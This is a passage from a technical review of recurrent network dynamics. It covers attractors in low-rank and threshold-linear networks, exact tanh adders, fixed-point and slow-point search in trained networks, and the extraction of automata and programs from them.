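where σ is the covariance between the entries of m and n. The gain G(k) is the average slope of tanh across the units, which is 1 at k = 0 and falls as the units saturate. The network therefore behaves much like the single unit with weight w, and has two stable states when σ is above 1. A higher rank does not increase this number. Beiran and colleagues found that one population with zero means supports at most two stable fixed points, whatever its rank. The covariances then form an R × R matrix, and if its leading eigenvalues are a ± ib with a above 1, the network has a stable limit cycle instead. On the cycle the gain must equal 1/a to balance the leak, so the state rotates at a rate of b/a.

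If the leading eigenvalues are equal, the equations for an infinite rank-two network predict a ring of fixed points. Randomly sampling the weights makes the eigenvalues unequal. In simulations with 1,000 units, usually only two stable fixed points remained on the ring, and the state drifted slowly towards one of them.

A network with a second population of units can have more than two stable states. Beiran and colleagues gave one half of the units a covariance of −10 and large entries in m, and the other half a covariance of 4.5 and small entries. Near k = 0 the average feedback is −2.75, so zero is stable. As k grows, the units with large entries saturate first and their negative feedback disappears. The remaining feedback of up to 2.25 exceeds the leak and drives k outwards until the other half saturates too. The network therefore has three stable states, even though its connection matrix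 has rank one.

Beiran and colleagues proved that with enough populations and a constant input, a network of rank R can approximate any R-dimensional flow on a bounded region. The proof does not give the number of populations needed. Like the Neural Engineering Framework, their construction method sets some parameters at random and finds the rest by regression, but it yields the statistics of the weights rather than individual weights.

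They tested it on the Van der Pol oscillator, a two-variable system with a limit cycle, using a grid of 900 points. With 15 populations, the network produced a similar cycle with some error in shape and frequency. With 35, the match was considerably closer in the equations for infinite networks, but not necessarily in simulations with 2,000 units per population, because random sampling errors increased with the number of populations. Trischler and D'Eleuterio used only 50 hidden units with individually fitted weights for an oscillator of this type, while Beiran's networks need many thousands, though losing any one unit should matter little. Researchers later fitted low-rank networks to trained ones to recover equations like these from an unknown network.

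### Reading attractors from the wiring

For some networks of threshold units, a diagram of the connections is enough to find certain attractors. Each unit is either silent or responds linearly, so the network is linear as long as the same units remain active. *Robust motifs of threshold-linear networks* (2019) notes that there is generally at most one fixed point for each set of active units.

 With 20 units there are about a million regions, so checking them one by one soon becomes impractical.

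In *Fixed points of competitive threshold-linear networks*, Curto, Geneson and Morrison (2018) proved a series of graph rules that replace this search in a special family of networks. In each network, all units inhibit one another and receive the same constant input, and a directed graph determines the weights. If the graph has an arrow from one unit to another, the weight is slightly weaker than −1, such as −0.9. If there is no arrow, the weight is slightly stronger than −1, such as −1.2.

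A short calculation shows how the graph determines a fixed point. Suppose the constant input is 1 and only one unit is active, with activity 1. A unit that receives no arrow from it has a total input of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and stays silent. A unit that receives one has a total input of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and becomes active. A unit can therefore stay active alone only if no arrow leaves it. Two units with arrows in both directions can be active together, like the earlier pair with weights of −0.9, as long as no third unit receives arrows from both.

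When arrows connect three units in a ring, each unit has an outgoing arrow and no pair has arrows in both directions. All three units are equally active at the only fixed point, which is unstable because small disturbances grow at a rate of 0.05. Inhibition keeps the activities bounded, so the state has to keep moving, and the units become active one after another in the order of the arrows. *Predicting neural network dynamics via graphical analysis* (Morrison and Curto, 2018) gives an algorithm that predicts such sequences from the graph.

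These rules predict the kind of dynamics in one class of networks, but Talpir and Schneidman (2026) point out in *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* that the rules do not show which wiring can perform a given task. To study that question, they trained networks with all 4,096 possible wirings of four neurons without self-connections on each of the 65,536 functions that turn four bits into one. Most wirings learned few functions perfectly, and those with cycles of two or three neurons tended to do best. Each network had ten attempts at each function, so some failures may be due to the training rather than the wiring.

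### Exact addition with two or three units

Binary addition has a simple algorithm that uses one bit of memory. Starting from the last digits, it adds each pair of bits to the carry, outputs the sum bit and stores the new carry. Anselmi (2026), in *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs*, proved that tanh networks with two, three or four units can do this without error for numbers of any length.

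The three-unit version is easy to follow. Let S be the number of 1s in the current pair of bits. Every unit receives the signal v = 4S + 2h₁, where h₁ is the previous activity of unit 1, and the new activities are

h₁ = tanh(v − 4.5), h₂ = tanh(v − 1), h₃ = tanh(v − 8).

Unit 1 stores the carry as a value near +1 or −1. The signal v is therefore close to −2, 2, 6 or 10 when the total, including the carry, is 0, 1, 2 or 3. The three units act as thresholds between these values, and the sum bit is 1 when h₂ + h₃ − h₁ is positive.

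| Total | h₁ (new carry) | h₂ | h₃ | h₂ + h₃ − h₁ | Sum bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 |

The actual activities only approximate these values, so the proof has to show that the errors do not accumulate. Anselmi counts any h₁ from 0.7 to 1 as a carry of 1 and any h₁ from −1 to −0.7 as a carry of 0. If h₁ starts in either interval, then for every possible input the next h₁ falls in the interval for the correct new carry. The margin is smallest for a carry of 1 with S = 1, where h₁ = 0.7 becomes tanh(0.9) = 0.716.

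Unit 1 is the bistable unit with w = 2 from the earlier sections, with an external input of −4.5, −0.5 or 3.5. The two large inputs set the carry to 0 or 1. The input of −0.5 has to leave the carry unchanged, and its magnitude is just below the threshold of 0.533 at which the unit would lose its upper stable state. Changing the constant from −4.5 to −4.54 pushes this input past the threshold. The network still adds short numbers correctly, but a carry disappears after passing through about 40 positions. Anselmi tested trained networks exhaustively on numbers of up to 14 bits, and also on random and adversarial inputs. The exhaustive tests would miss this fault.

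Anselmi found the two-unit adder by training on all 256 sums of two four-bit numbers. The loss was zero whenever the network gave the correct bit a probability between 0.90 and 0.98, and it penalised both lower and higher confidence. It reached zero after 8,717 passes through the data. Anselmi then simplified the weights by hand, which left a recurrent matrix of rank one. All memory is therefore in a single number, Z = −0.4h₁ − 0.25h₂, and the update is

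h₁ = tanh(0.25S + Z − 0.7), h₂ = tanh(−2.25S − 8.75Z + 3.5).

The sum bit is 1 when 4h₁ + h₂ + 1 is positive. Z represents a carry of 0 when it is between −0.058 and 0.015, and a carry of 1 when it is between 0.21 and 0.283. Anselmi calculated the full range of results for each of the six possible cases.

| Old carry | S | Range of the new Z | New carry | Sum bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.0115 to 0.0061 | 0 | 0 |
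| 0 | 1 | −0.0487 to −0.0379 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.2150 to 0.2760 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.0510 to −0.0351 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2262 to 0.2766 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.2164 to 0.2443 | 1 | 1 |

Every range lies strictly inside the correct interval, so the argument applies at every later step. Because of these margins, the network still works correctly despite sufficiently small changes to the weights or small rounding errors. Two units are the minimum because, with a carry of 0, the sum bit must be 1 when exactly one input bit is 1, and a single unit cannot compute this for the same reason it cannot compute the next parity.

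Anselmi argues that these margins explain why training can find an exact adder. The margins mean that the weights need not be infinitely precise, but they do not guarantee that gradient descent will find suitable weights. With only the 16 sums of two-bit numbers as training data, the search required 302,834 passes and a modified training method.

### The missing specification

All these constructions start from a complete description of what the state should do. This is the transition table for an automaton, the vector field for an oscillator, and the carry rule for an adder. People who train a network to recognise speech or translate text have examples of inputs and correct outputs, but no such description.

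Examples also constrain the dynamics much less than an equation does. Beiran and colleagues contrast their own method, which starts from a fully specified flow, with echo state networks, which start from a desired output and may use any internal dynamics that produce it. For some simple tasks, a person can invent the missing algorithm, and researchers have built networks by hand that find the second-largest number in a list, but this takes insight into each task.

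If only some of an automaton's transitions are known, one can program those into a network and use training to find the others. Carrasco and colleagues looked for encodings with small weights because large weights saturate the units and leave almost no gradient for training. The remaining weights usually start at small random values, and Stogin and colleagues warn that these act as noise on the programmed part and could make it unstable.

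## Finding the fixed points of a trained network (from 2013)

Nobody specifies the dynamics of a network that learns from examples alone, and they can't be seen in the weights when there are hundreds of units. Some stable fixed points are easy to find, because the network settles at one if it runs for long enough. Running the dynamics backwards leads to fixed points that are unstable in every direction. Neither method finds saddles, which matter for how a network switches from one stable state to another. Sussillo and Barak devised a search that can find all three kinds of point.

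### The search

Write the trained network as dx/dt = F(x), with its weights now fixed. Sussillo and Barak define

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²,

which is half the squared speed of the state. It is zero at fixed points and positive everywhere else, so a program can look for fixed points by minimising q. The search has five steps:

1. Run the network on its task and record the states it visits.
2. Choose many of these states at random and minimise q from each one, changing the state and leaving the weights alone.
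3. Keep the end points where q is below a chosen cut-off, and merge duplicates.
4. Compute the Jacobian at each remaining point, with its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.
5. Start the network just beside each unstable point to see where the state goes.

The search can end at a different fixed point from the one the network's own dynamics would reach. If the single unit with w = 2 starts at 0.5, its state rises to the stable point at 1.915. Minimising q from 0.5 leads to the unstable point at 0, because the unit moves more slowly the closer it is to 0. The search reaches 0 from every start between −0.881 and 0.881, and one of the stable points from starts further out.

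The eigenvalues then show what happens to small disturbances.

| What happens to the disturbance | Eigenvalue in continuous time | Eigenvalue in discrete time |
|---|---|---|
| It decays | Negative real part | Magnitude below 1 |
| It persists, so the network can store it | Close to 0 | Close to 1 |
| It grows | Positive real part | Magnitude above 1 |
| It rotates | Nonzero imaginary part, which gives the speed | Complex, with an angle that gives the turn per step |

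This linear description also works at slow points, where F is small but not zero. It holds there for disturbances large enough that their linear effect outweighs the remaining drift, but small enough that curvature doesn't matter.

### Minima that are not fixed points

The search can stop at a minimum where q is above zero. The gradient of q is

∇q = J<sup>T</sup>F,

where J is the Jacobian, and it has to be zero at any minimum. If F itself is not zero, then J<sup>T</sup> turns a nonzero list of numbers into zero, which only a singular matrix can do. The Jacobian must therefore have an eigenvalue of exactly zero. If it had none, some small step would change F in the direction opposite to F and so reduce the speed, and the state would not be a minimum. This gives a useful check: if q has stalled above zero and no eigenvalue is near zero, the search has not converged.

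Sussillo and Barak illustrate this with the system

dx₁/dt = x₂ − x₁² − ¼ − a, dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂.

The system has two fixed points when a is negative. They merge at a = 0 in a saddle-node bifurcation, and none exist when a is positive. At a = 0.3, q still has a local minimum at (0.5, 0.65), where both variables fall at a rate of 0.15. The eigenvalues there are 0 and −2, so trajectories converge quickly on a narrow channel and drift slowly through it.

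Such a remnant is called a ghost. In *Ghost mechanism*, Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025) define it as a point where the speed has a minimum above zero and disturbances in all the other directions decay.

### A memory for three bits

For their main demonstration, Sussillo and Barak used FORCE learning to train the output weights of a network with 1,000 units, three inputs and three outputs. Each input was usually zero but occasionally sent a brief pulse of +1 or −1. The matching output had to take the sign of the latest pulse and hold it, regardless of the other two inputs. The network had to store three independent bits, giving eight possible memories.

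They ran the network through all the transitions between memories, picked 600 of the states it visited and minimised q starting from each. The search found 26 distinct fixed points.

| Fixed points | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 8 | One for each memory |
| Saddles with one unstable direction | 16 | Borders between memories |
| Points with four unstable directions | 2 | No obvious use |

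As in the one-unit memory, a pulse flips a bit only if it pushes the state past the border between two basins, which here runs through a saddle. To test this, Sussillo and Barak studied the transition of the first bit from −1 to +1, raising the size of the pulse from 0 to 1 in small steps. As the pulse grew, the state came closer to the saddle and then switched to the new memory.

Twelve pairs of memories differ in a single bit, so the network needed only one saddle per pair. It had more than one between some memories, unlike networks that people design to store eight patterns.

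### Oscillations and a plane of slow points

The same search helped with a network whose activity never settles. Its 200 units received a constant input specifying one of 51 frequencies, and it had to output a sine wave of that frequency. For each input, Sussillo and Barak found a fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, with two unstable directions and 198 stable ones. The unstable directions had a pair of complex eigenvalues whose imaginary part closely matched the required frequency. This agreement was not guaranteed, because the oscillation stays far from the fixed point, but the linear term of the approximation remained at least twice as large as the quadratic term throughout.

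A third network, of 100 units, had to output the average of the last two pulses it had received, so it needed to store two continuous values. A plane of fixed points could store them. The search found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, each with two eigenvalues near zero, rather than a true plane attractor. Only two points on the sheet were true fixed points. Elsewhere on it the state drifted, but too slowly to matter much during a trial of about 30 seconds.

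Sussillo and Barak then added random noise to the recurrent weights. The sheet remained, but with faster drift, as the persistence of slow manifolds would suggest. The mean squared error stayed below 0.01.

### Choosing which evidence counts

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, used the method to study how the brain ignores irrelevant signals. Two monkeys watched a cloud of moving coloured dots. A cue told them whether to judge the main direction of motion or the main colour, and they answered by looking at one of two targets. When they were judging colour, strong motion had almost no effect on their choices, but it still changed prefrontal activity, and by more than moderate motion did when they were judging motion. This did not fit the common hypothesis that the brain filters out the irrelevant signal before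 it reaches the prefrontal cortex, where the decision takes shape. The colour signal in one of the monkeys was ambiguous.

Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a similar task. The network received noisy motion and colour signals, together with an input that indicated the context, and had to output +1 or −1 at the end. With the sensory signals off, the search found a row of fixed points in each context. One eigenvalue at each point was close to zero and the others were strongly negative, so the row was an approximate line attractor. It had a stable point at each end, one for each choice. Relevant evidence moved the state along the line, and the state's position recorded the total relevant evidence so far.

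This left the question of why irrelevant evidence did not move the state in the same way. A system with two variables shows how the network solved the problem. Let x be the position along the line and y the distance from it:

dx/dt = c y, dy/dt = −y.

Suppose a motion pulse adds 1 to both x and y, while a colour pulse adds 1 to x and subtracts 1 from y. Each pulse initially moves the state by 1 along the line. As y decays, x changes by a further c times the initial value of y.

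| | Final shift after a motion pulse | Final shift after a colour pulse |
|---|---|---|
| Motion context, c = 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Colour context, c = −1 | 0 | 2 |

The sum x + cy stays constant while the state returns to the line, so it determines the final shift. Mante and colleagues call the corresponding direction, here (1, c), the selection vector. It is the left eigenvector of the Jacobian for the eigenvalue zero, and the line runs along the right eigenvector. The eigenvalues in this example are 0 and −1 in both contexts, so they don't show how the contexts differ.

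In the trained network, too, both kinds of pulse initially moved the state along the line, and the relaxation then reversed the effect of the irrelevant pulse. The weights were the same in both contexts, but the context input changes the slopes of the units' response functions, and therefore the Jacobian, much as learned biases do.

The line attractor depended on the training conditions. When Mante and colleagues trained a network only on strong signals without internal noise, it didn't need to accumulate evidence for long and developed a saddle between two stable points instead. Another network, trained to reach a decision with growing urgency, had one stable point and a curve of slow points along which the state drifted towards it. Both networks still selected the relevant input through the left eigenvector.

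The analysis explains the trained network better than it explains the monkeys. In the recordings, the motion and colour signals faded before the dots disappeared, but in the network they did not. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, later fitted linear models directly to prefrontal recordings. Models in which the context changed the recurrent dynamics fitted as well as models in which it slightly changed the inputs. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* reports that animals can perform such a task equally well using different solutions.

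### Counting good and bad words

Those networks were trained on artificial tasks. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained and studied networks that read a review word by word and decide whether it is positive or negative. They used LSTMs, two other gated designs and standard recurrent networks, and three collections of reviews.

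In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, a search found about 500 approximate fixed points along a single curve. Positive words pushed the state towards one end of the curve and negative words towards the other, while neutral words had little effect. The output weights pointed along the curve, so the network's prediction depended on how far along it the state had moved.

The eigenvalues show how long the network retains this count. In discrete time, a disturbance with eigenvalue λ fades to 37% of its size in 1/|ln|λ|| steps. The slowest pattern took about 1,000 words to fade this much, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of about 0.999, and the next two took about 100 words. By the end of an average Yelp review, which has about 175 words, the slowest pattern still retains about 84% of the effect of the first word, and the next two retain about 17%.

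Nearly all combinations of network design and data produced similar dynamics, although a standard network trained on Yelp reviews also had an unstable oscillation. The task may explain much of this similarity. Logistic regression on word counts, which ignores word order, did almost as well as the best recurrent network on two of the datasets and better on the third.

| Reviews | Accuracy from word counts | Best recurrent network |
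|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.4% | 95.8% |
| IMDB | 88.5% | 88.0% |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 79.7% | 80.3% |

A line attractor that adds up the sentiment of individual words cannot explain how a network handles "not bad". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examined this with an artificial language in which "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" reversed the meaning of the next four. The trained network still had a line attractor, but it also had faster patterns of activity. The study linked "extremely" to a pattern that decayed after a single step and "not" to patterns that lasted longer.

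The linear description was accurate for single steps. Maheswaranathan and colleagues approximated each step of the LSTM using the Jacobian at the nearest fixed point and found a typical error of about 10%. Over many steps the errors accumulated, and the linearised network classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the drop in performance came from errors in the approximation, not from linearity itself.

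### What the search can miss

Minimising q from one state leads to one nearby minimum, so the result depends on where the search starts. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) used six starting points for each of two rhythms: a state based on the average activity and five slightly perturbed copies of it. Such a search can confirm a fixed point near the usual activity but reveals little about the rest of the state space. Even 600 starts, as in the three-bit network, do not prove that every fixed point was found.

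Researchers also have to decide how slow a point must be. *JEDI* (2026) used a speed tolerance of 10<sup>−15</sup> for a network trained on a memory task and 10<sup>−9</sup> for recordings from motor cortex. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) started its search from 1,000 states in each of two memory periods and calculated eigenvalues only at the 100 slowest points it found.

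The choice can decide whether a network seems to have a fixed point at all. Take the system

dx/dt = μ + x²

with μ = 0.0001. The right-hand side is always positive, so there is no fixed point. But the state needs a time of π/√μ, or about 314 units, to pass from large negative to large positive values, and it spends most of that time near zero. At x = 0 the slope is zero, as it has to be at a minimum with q above zero, and q is 5 × 10<sup>−9</sup>. A cut-off of 10<sup>−8</sup> would count this as a fixed point and a cut-off of 10<sup>−10</sup> would not. With μ = −0.0001, by contrast, there really are two fixed points, at ±0.01.

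Sussillo and Barak reply that the distinction between a fixed point and a very slow point often makes no practical difference. Few tasks require unlimited memory, and noise can make the two indistinguishable. Over 20 units of time, the two values of μ produce almost the same movement near zero. The distinction does matter for predicting what the network will do on trials much longer than those in training.

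Some networks rely on a ghost. A state that starts at zero takes π/(2√μ) to escape, about 157 time units in this example, so a network can use the ghost to time a delay. Doubling the delay requires dividing μ by four. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) calculates that the largest workable learning rate in a simple model falls with the fourth power of the delay, so doubling the delay divides that rate by 16. Dinc and colleagues found that ghosts appeared in low-rank networks just before the networks suddenly improved at memory tasks, and they saw similar behaviour in networks without the rank restriction.

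Another limitation is that a fixed point exists only for a particular constant input. The sine-wave network had different fixed points for each frequency, and a network processing a review receives a new input at every word. Maheswaranathan and colleagues searched for fixed points with the input set to zero. Using the average word instead gave similar results, but that average was very close to zero. Sussillo and Barak left continuously varying inputs as an open problem.

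Fixed points do not always give such a simple account of a language task. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, studied networks that identify what a user wants, such as playing a song or booking a table. By the end of a sentence, the network's state had reached one of several separate outer regions of the state space, one for each intent. But the number and type of fixed points depended on the size of the network and the kind of unit.

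### Exact search in piecewise-linear networks

For networks of threshold units, a program can calculate fixed points exactly and find cycles as well. The networks that Eisenmann and colleagues studied have the update

z(t+1) = A z(t) + W max(z(t), 0) + h,

where A is a diagonal matrix and max(z(t), 0) is the threshold function. For any assumed pattern of positive units, a fixed point is the solution of a set of linear equations. The signs of the solution must then agree with that pattern. If they do, the fixed point is real. If they do not, the program takes the signs of the false solution as its next guess and solves again.

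One unit is enough to show the procedure. Let

z(t+1) = 0.5z(t) − 2 max(z(t), 0) + 1.

If z is negative, the equation z = 0.5z + 1 gives z = 2, which contradicts the assumption. If z is positive, the equation becomes z = −1.5z + 1, which gives z = 0.4, a consistent solution. This fixed point is unstable because each step multiplies a small disturbance by −1.5. To find a two-step cycle, the program solves for one positive and one negative state together, which gives 0.857 and −0.286. This cycle is stable because each round reduces a small disturbance to 0.75 of its size. A search for fixed points alone would find only the unstable point at 0.4 and miss the attractor.

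For cycles of k steps, a network of M units has about 2<sup>Mk</sup> combinations of patterns. Following the false solutions was far faster than checking them all. In two-unit networks, the number of patterns examined before finding the first cycle grew roughly in proportion to the cycle's length. In larger networks built around a known fixed point, the growth depended on the eigenvalues but was much slower than exponential in realistic cases. Each point the program finds is exact, but it is certain to find every point only in the limit of unlimited restarts, so a finite search can miss some. The method does not apply directly to tanh networks or LSTMs.

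Eisenmann and colleagues trained such a network on the voltage of a rodent neuron. The trained network had about a million linear regions. The search found a stable 39-step cycle that corresponded to the neuron's spikes. A search restricted to fixed points could not have found this cycle.

They also ran the search repeatedly during training, when the loss sometimes jumped. At one jump, a bifurcation sent the network's state towards minus infinity, and the network lost the spiking behaviour it had almost learned. The update z(t+1) = az(t) + h shows how this can happen. Its fixed point, h/(1 − a), goes to infinity as a approaches 1, and the derivative of the fixed point with respect to a grows even faster. Eisenmann and colleagues proved that the gradient of the loss tends to infinity at this type of bifurcation if the network starts in the basin of the fixed point or cycle involved. They also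 proved that the gradient tends to zero at another type, where a fixed point or cycle meets the border between two linear regions.

Generalised teacher forcing can avoid the first type. It starts each training step from a mixture of the network's own state and a state computed from the data. Eisenmann and colleagues proved that a large enough share of the data-based state prevents this bifurcation from disrupting training. If the norms of A and W add up to 1.25, for example, any share between 20% and 100% is enough.

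### A fixed point that moves

The Continuous Thought Machine (Darlow and colleagues, 2025) is a recurrent network that processes a single image over many internal steps. The version for the ImageNet collection of photographs has 4,096 units and takes 50 steps. At each step it attends to parts of the image, updates its state and adds to a record of which units have been active together. It computes its answer from this record. A fixed-point analysis needs a constant update rule, but the rule for this network's state keeps changing because the record and the recent history of the units both affect the next step.

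Hannagan (2026), in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, therefore froze the record, the recent history and the image features at a given step and applied the resulting rule repeatedly. The state converged to a fixed point in 3,055 of 3,072 cases, taken from 256 images, and Hannagan found none in the other 17. Unlike minimising q, this procedure finds only attracting points and would miss any saddles. A further 3,456 runs from other starting states all converged to the same points as before, so there was no sign of a second basin.

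In the working network, the fixed point moves at every step, and the state trails one step behind it. On average, the state was 5.9 away from the previous step's fixed point, 41.4 from the current one and 40.7 from the one two steps back. The state lags largely because the attraction is so strong. A single step typically removes about 89% of the distance to the fixed point, so the state almost reaches it, but by then the fixed point has moved by about 37.

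The network's accuracy also depends on this movement. When Hannagan froze the state after step 10 or 20 while the record kept accumulating, accuracy fell from 73% to 2–3%. Therefore, unlike in the three-bit memory, a single fixed point does not represent the decision.

To find out what training had contributed, Hannagan repeated the analysis on an untrained network and on one with trained image features but untrained recurrent weights.

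| Network | Median size of the largest eigenvalue | Greatest one-step stretch, relative to that eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.05 | About 7 times |
| Trained image features, untrained recurrence | 0.24 | About 7 times |
| Fully trained | 0.15 | About 23 times |

All the eigenvalues were below 1 in magnitude in every case, so the attracting fixed point comes from the architecture and existed before any learning. Without the untrained networks for comparison, it would have been easy to mistake the attraction and the resulting lag for something the network had learned in order to classify images. The eight stable points of the three-bit memory are more likely to have been learned, because an untrained network is unlikely to have one for each required output.

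Training increased how much the network can stretch a disturbance before it decays. For example, a matrix with 0.1 in both diagonal entries, 3 in the upper right corner and 0 in the lower left has only the eigenvalue 0.1, yet it turns the disturbance (0, 1) into (3, 0.1) and then (0.6, 0.01) before the disturbance becomes small. In the trained network, the greatest stretch in one step was typically 3.2-fold, while the untrained network shrank disturbances in every direction. Hannagan leaves open what purpose this stretching serves.

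## Replacing a trained network with a simpler model of it (from 2018)

Fixed points describe a trained network at a few places in its state space. A surrogate model is a complete but simpler system that someone fits to the network to explain it. It may be a table of rules, a short program or a network of eight units. It is useful only if a person can understand it and it behaves like the network, preferably also in situations that weren't used to fit it.

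### Grouping states into an automaton

A finite automaton is the natural simpler model of a network that reads strings of symbols. Watrous and Kuhn (1991), in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, and Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992), in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks on simple languages and then extracted automata from them. Most early methods divide the network's state space into cells and treat each cell as one state of the automaton. To find the transitions between states, a program takes a sample state from each cell, feeds in each symbol and records which cell the network reaches.

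The result depends on how the network's states are divided into cells. Omlin and Giles divided the range of every unit into equal intervals. With two intervals per unit, a network of eight units has 256 cells, but one of 50 units has about 10<sup>15</sup>. Clustering only the states that the network visits avoids this growth, but the researcher has to guess the number of clusters, and too few will merge states that need to stay separate.

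*Fool's Gold*, a critique of this early work, points out that such methods can return an automaton even when the network does not behave like one. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1 that doubles at each step, with any whole part dropped, and the range is split into two cells at 0.5. From 0.1 the state moves to 0.2, in the same cell, but from 0.4 it moves to 0.8, in the other cell. The extracted rule therefore depends on which state the program sampled. Finer cells only delay the problem, because two states 0.001 apart are about 0.5 apart after nine steps.

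Casey (1996) proved in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks* that a network cannot behave like this if it robustly performs an automaton's computation. Such a network needs separate regions of state space, which correspond to the states of the minimal automaton, the one with the fewest states for the task. The textbook page *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* describes these regions as non-overlapping closed sets with interiors, so none is just a point or a thin line.

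Noise explains both conditions. If noise can shift the state slightly in any direction, the network may be anywhere in a small ball after reading a string, and it must give correct answers from every point in that ball. If two strings lead to different states of the minimal automaton, some continuation has different correct answers for each, so the network can't use the same state for both. The compiled parity network with H = 6 has two such regions, one where the first activity is above 0.9 and the second is below 0.1, and one where these are reversed. Casey's theorem justifies looking for such regions in a robust network, but a trained network may not be robust.

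### Learning an automaton from queries

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017; presented at a conference in 2018) removed the need to choose the cells in advance. Its method uses Angluin's 1987 algorithm L*, which requires a way to check whether a given string belongs to the language and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the check must also return a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies.

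Running the trained network on a string answers the first kind of question, since the network either accepts or rejects it. Suppose the network has learned parity and accepts strings with an even number of 1s. It accepts the empty string and 0 but rejects 1, so the automaton needs a second state for strings like 1. L* then tests what happens when another symbol is added to these strings.

| String so far | Network's answer | Answer after a further 0 | Answer after a further 1 |
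|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | accept | reject |
| 1 | reject | reject | accept |

Every answer in the last two columns fits one of the two states already found. L* therefore proposes the correct two-state automaton after the network has read only five strings.

L* needs counterexamples when different states give the same immediate answer. For example, a network that accepts strings whose number of 1s is divisible by three rejects 1, 10 and 11, so L* first proposes an automaton with a single rejecting state. That automaton rejects 111, but the network accepts it. The strings 1 and 11 must therefore lead to different states, because adding a 1 to the first gives a rejected string and adding a 1 to the second gives an accepted one. L* then adds the missing third state.

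Because a proposed automaton cannot be compared with a network on every possible string, Weiss and colleagues compare it with a second approximation, which divides the network's state space into cells and starts with a single cell. When the two approximations classify a string differently, the program runs the network on that string. If the automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample. If the cells are too coarse, the program splits one of them. The first split produces many cells at once to prevent the search from ending too early. The search ends when the two approximations agree, but this does not prove that either one matches the network.

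The method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds for each of seven standard small languages. It recovered the exact target language in 36 of 54 further tests on randomly generated languages. For gated networks trained on automata with ten states and three symbols, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on at least 99.8% of random strings on average, including strings of 1,000 symbols. A method that divides each unit's range into two intervals failed to produce a complete automaton from the same networks in 1,000 seconds.

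Counterexamples can also reveal mistakes in the network. A gated network had learned to recognise balanced brackets with no errors on about 44,600 training strings. This language is not regular, so a finite automaton can match it only up to a certain depth of nesting. Successive counterexamples raised that depth to eight, and one of the last counterexamples was an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted. When Weiss and colleagues tested the proposed automata with random strings instead, they reached a depth of only two and did not find the error.

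Another network learned to recognise simple email addresses and made no errors on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The method found short strings with no @ sign that this network accepted within seconds of starting. The last complete automaton the method produced had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton can represent what this network learned.

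### From states to a program

Even an accurate automaton can be hard to read if it has hundreds of states. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system that automatically turns trained networks into short Python programs. It first searches for a small network that performs the task perfectly on test data, then simplifies the weights by changing the coordinates of the state space. If the recurrent update is linear with matrix W, replacing the state h with Ah and W with AWA<sup>−1</sup>, and adjusting the other weights to match, leaves the output unchanged. For a network that adds the last five numbers, the program extracted without this simplification contained constants such as 198 and 483, while the program extracted with it stores the five numbers and adds them.

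MIPS then clusters the network's states and tries to match the clusters to bits or whole numbers. For example, if a single unit takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the values are 1.5k + 0.2 for k = 1, 2, 4 and 5. The network's update then becomes a table of whole numbers, and MIPS searches for short formulas to turn the table into code. In a network that added binary numbers, the states formed four clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry, and MIPS produced the usual carrying algorithm.

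MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks in the benchmark. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest language model, wrote correct programs from examples for 30 tasks, but failed on 13 that MIPS solved.

| Kind of task | Solved by MIPS | Not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers digit by digit | Base 2 | Bases 3 to 7 |
| Parity | All bits so far, or the last two or three | The last four bits |
| Running sum with wrap-around | Modulo 3 | Modulo 4 to 8 |
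| Summary of a list | Sum of all numbers so far | Largest, smallest or most frequent number |
| Brackets | – | Whether they are balanced so far |

Michaud and colleagues describe two main causes of failure. In some networks, noise and nonlinearity distorted the clusters, so a few entries in the table were wrong and no short formula fitted the table. Other networks, including those that had to output the most frequent number, stored information in continuous values instead of discrete states. The benchmark contains only tasks that a network had learned perfectly, so the success rate does not count failures of training.

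A task counted as solved if the program performed it correctly, which is weaker than showing that the program matches the network on all inputs. Michaud and colleagues also proved that the extracted adder program is correct for binary numbers of any length, but the proof does not cover the network. The altered version of Anselmi's three-unit adder fails only on long numbers, so clustering its states on short numbers would probably lead to the same correct program and hide the fault.

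### Switching between linear models

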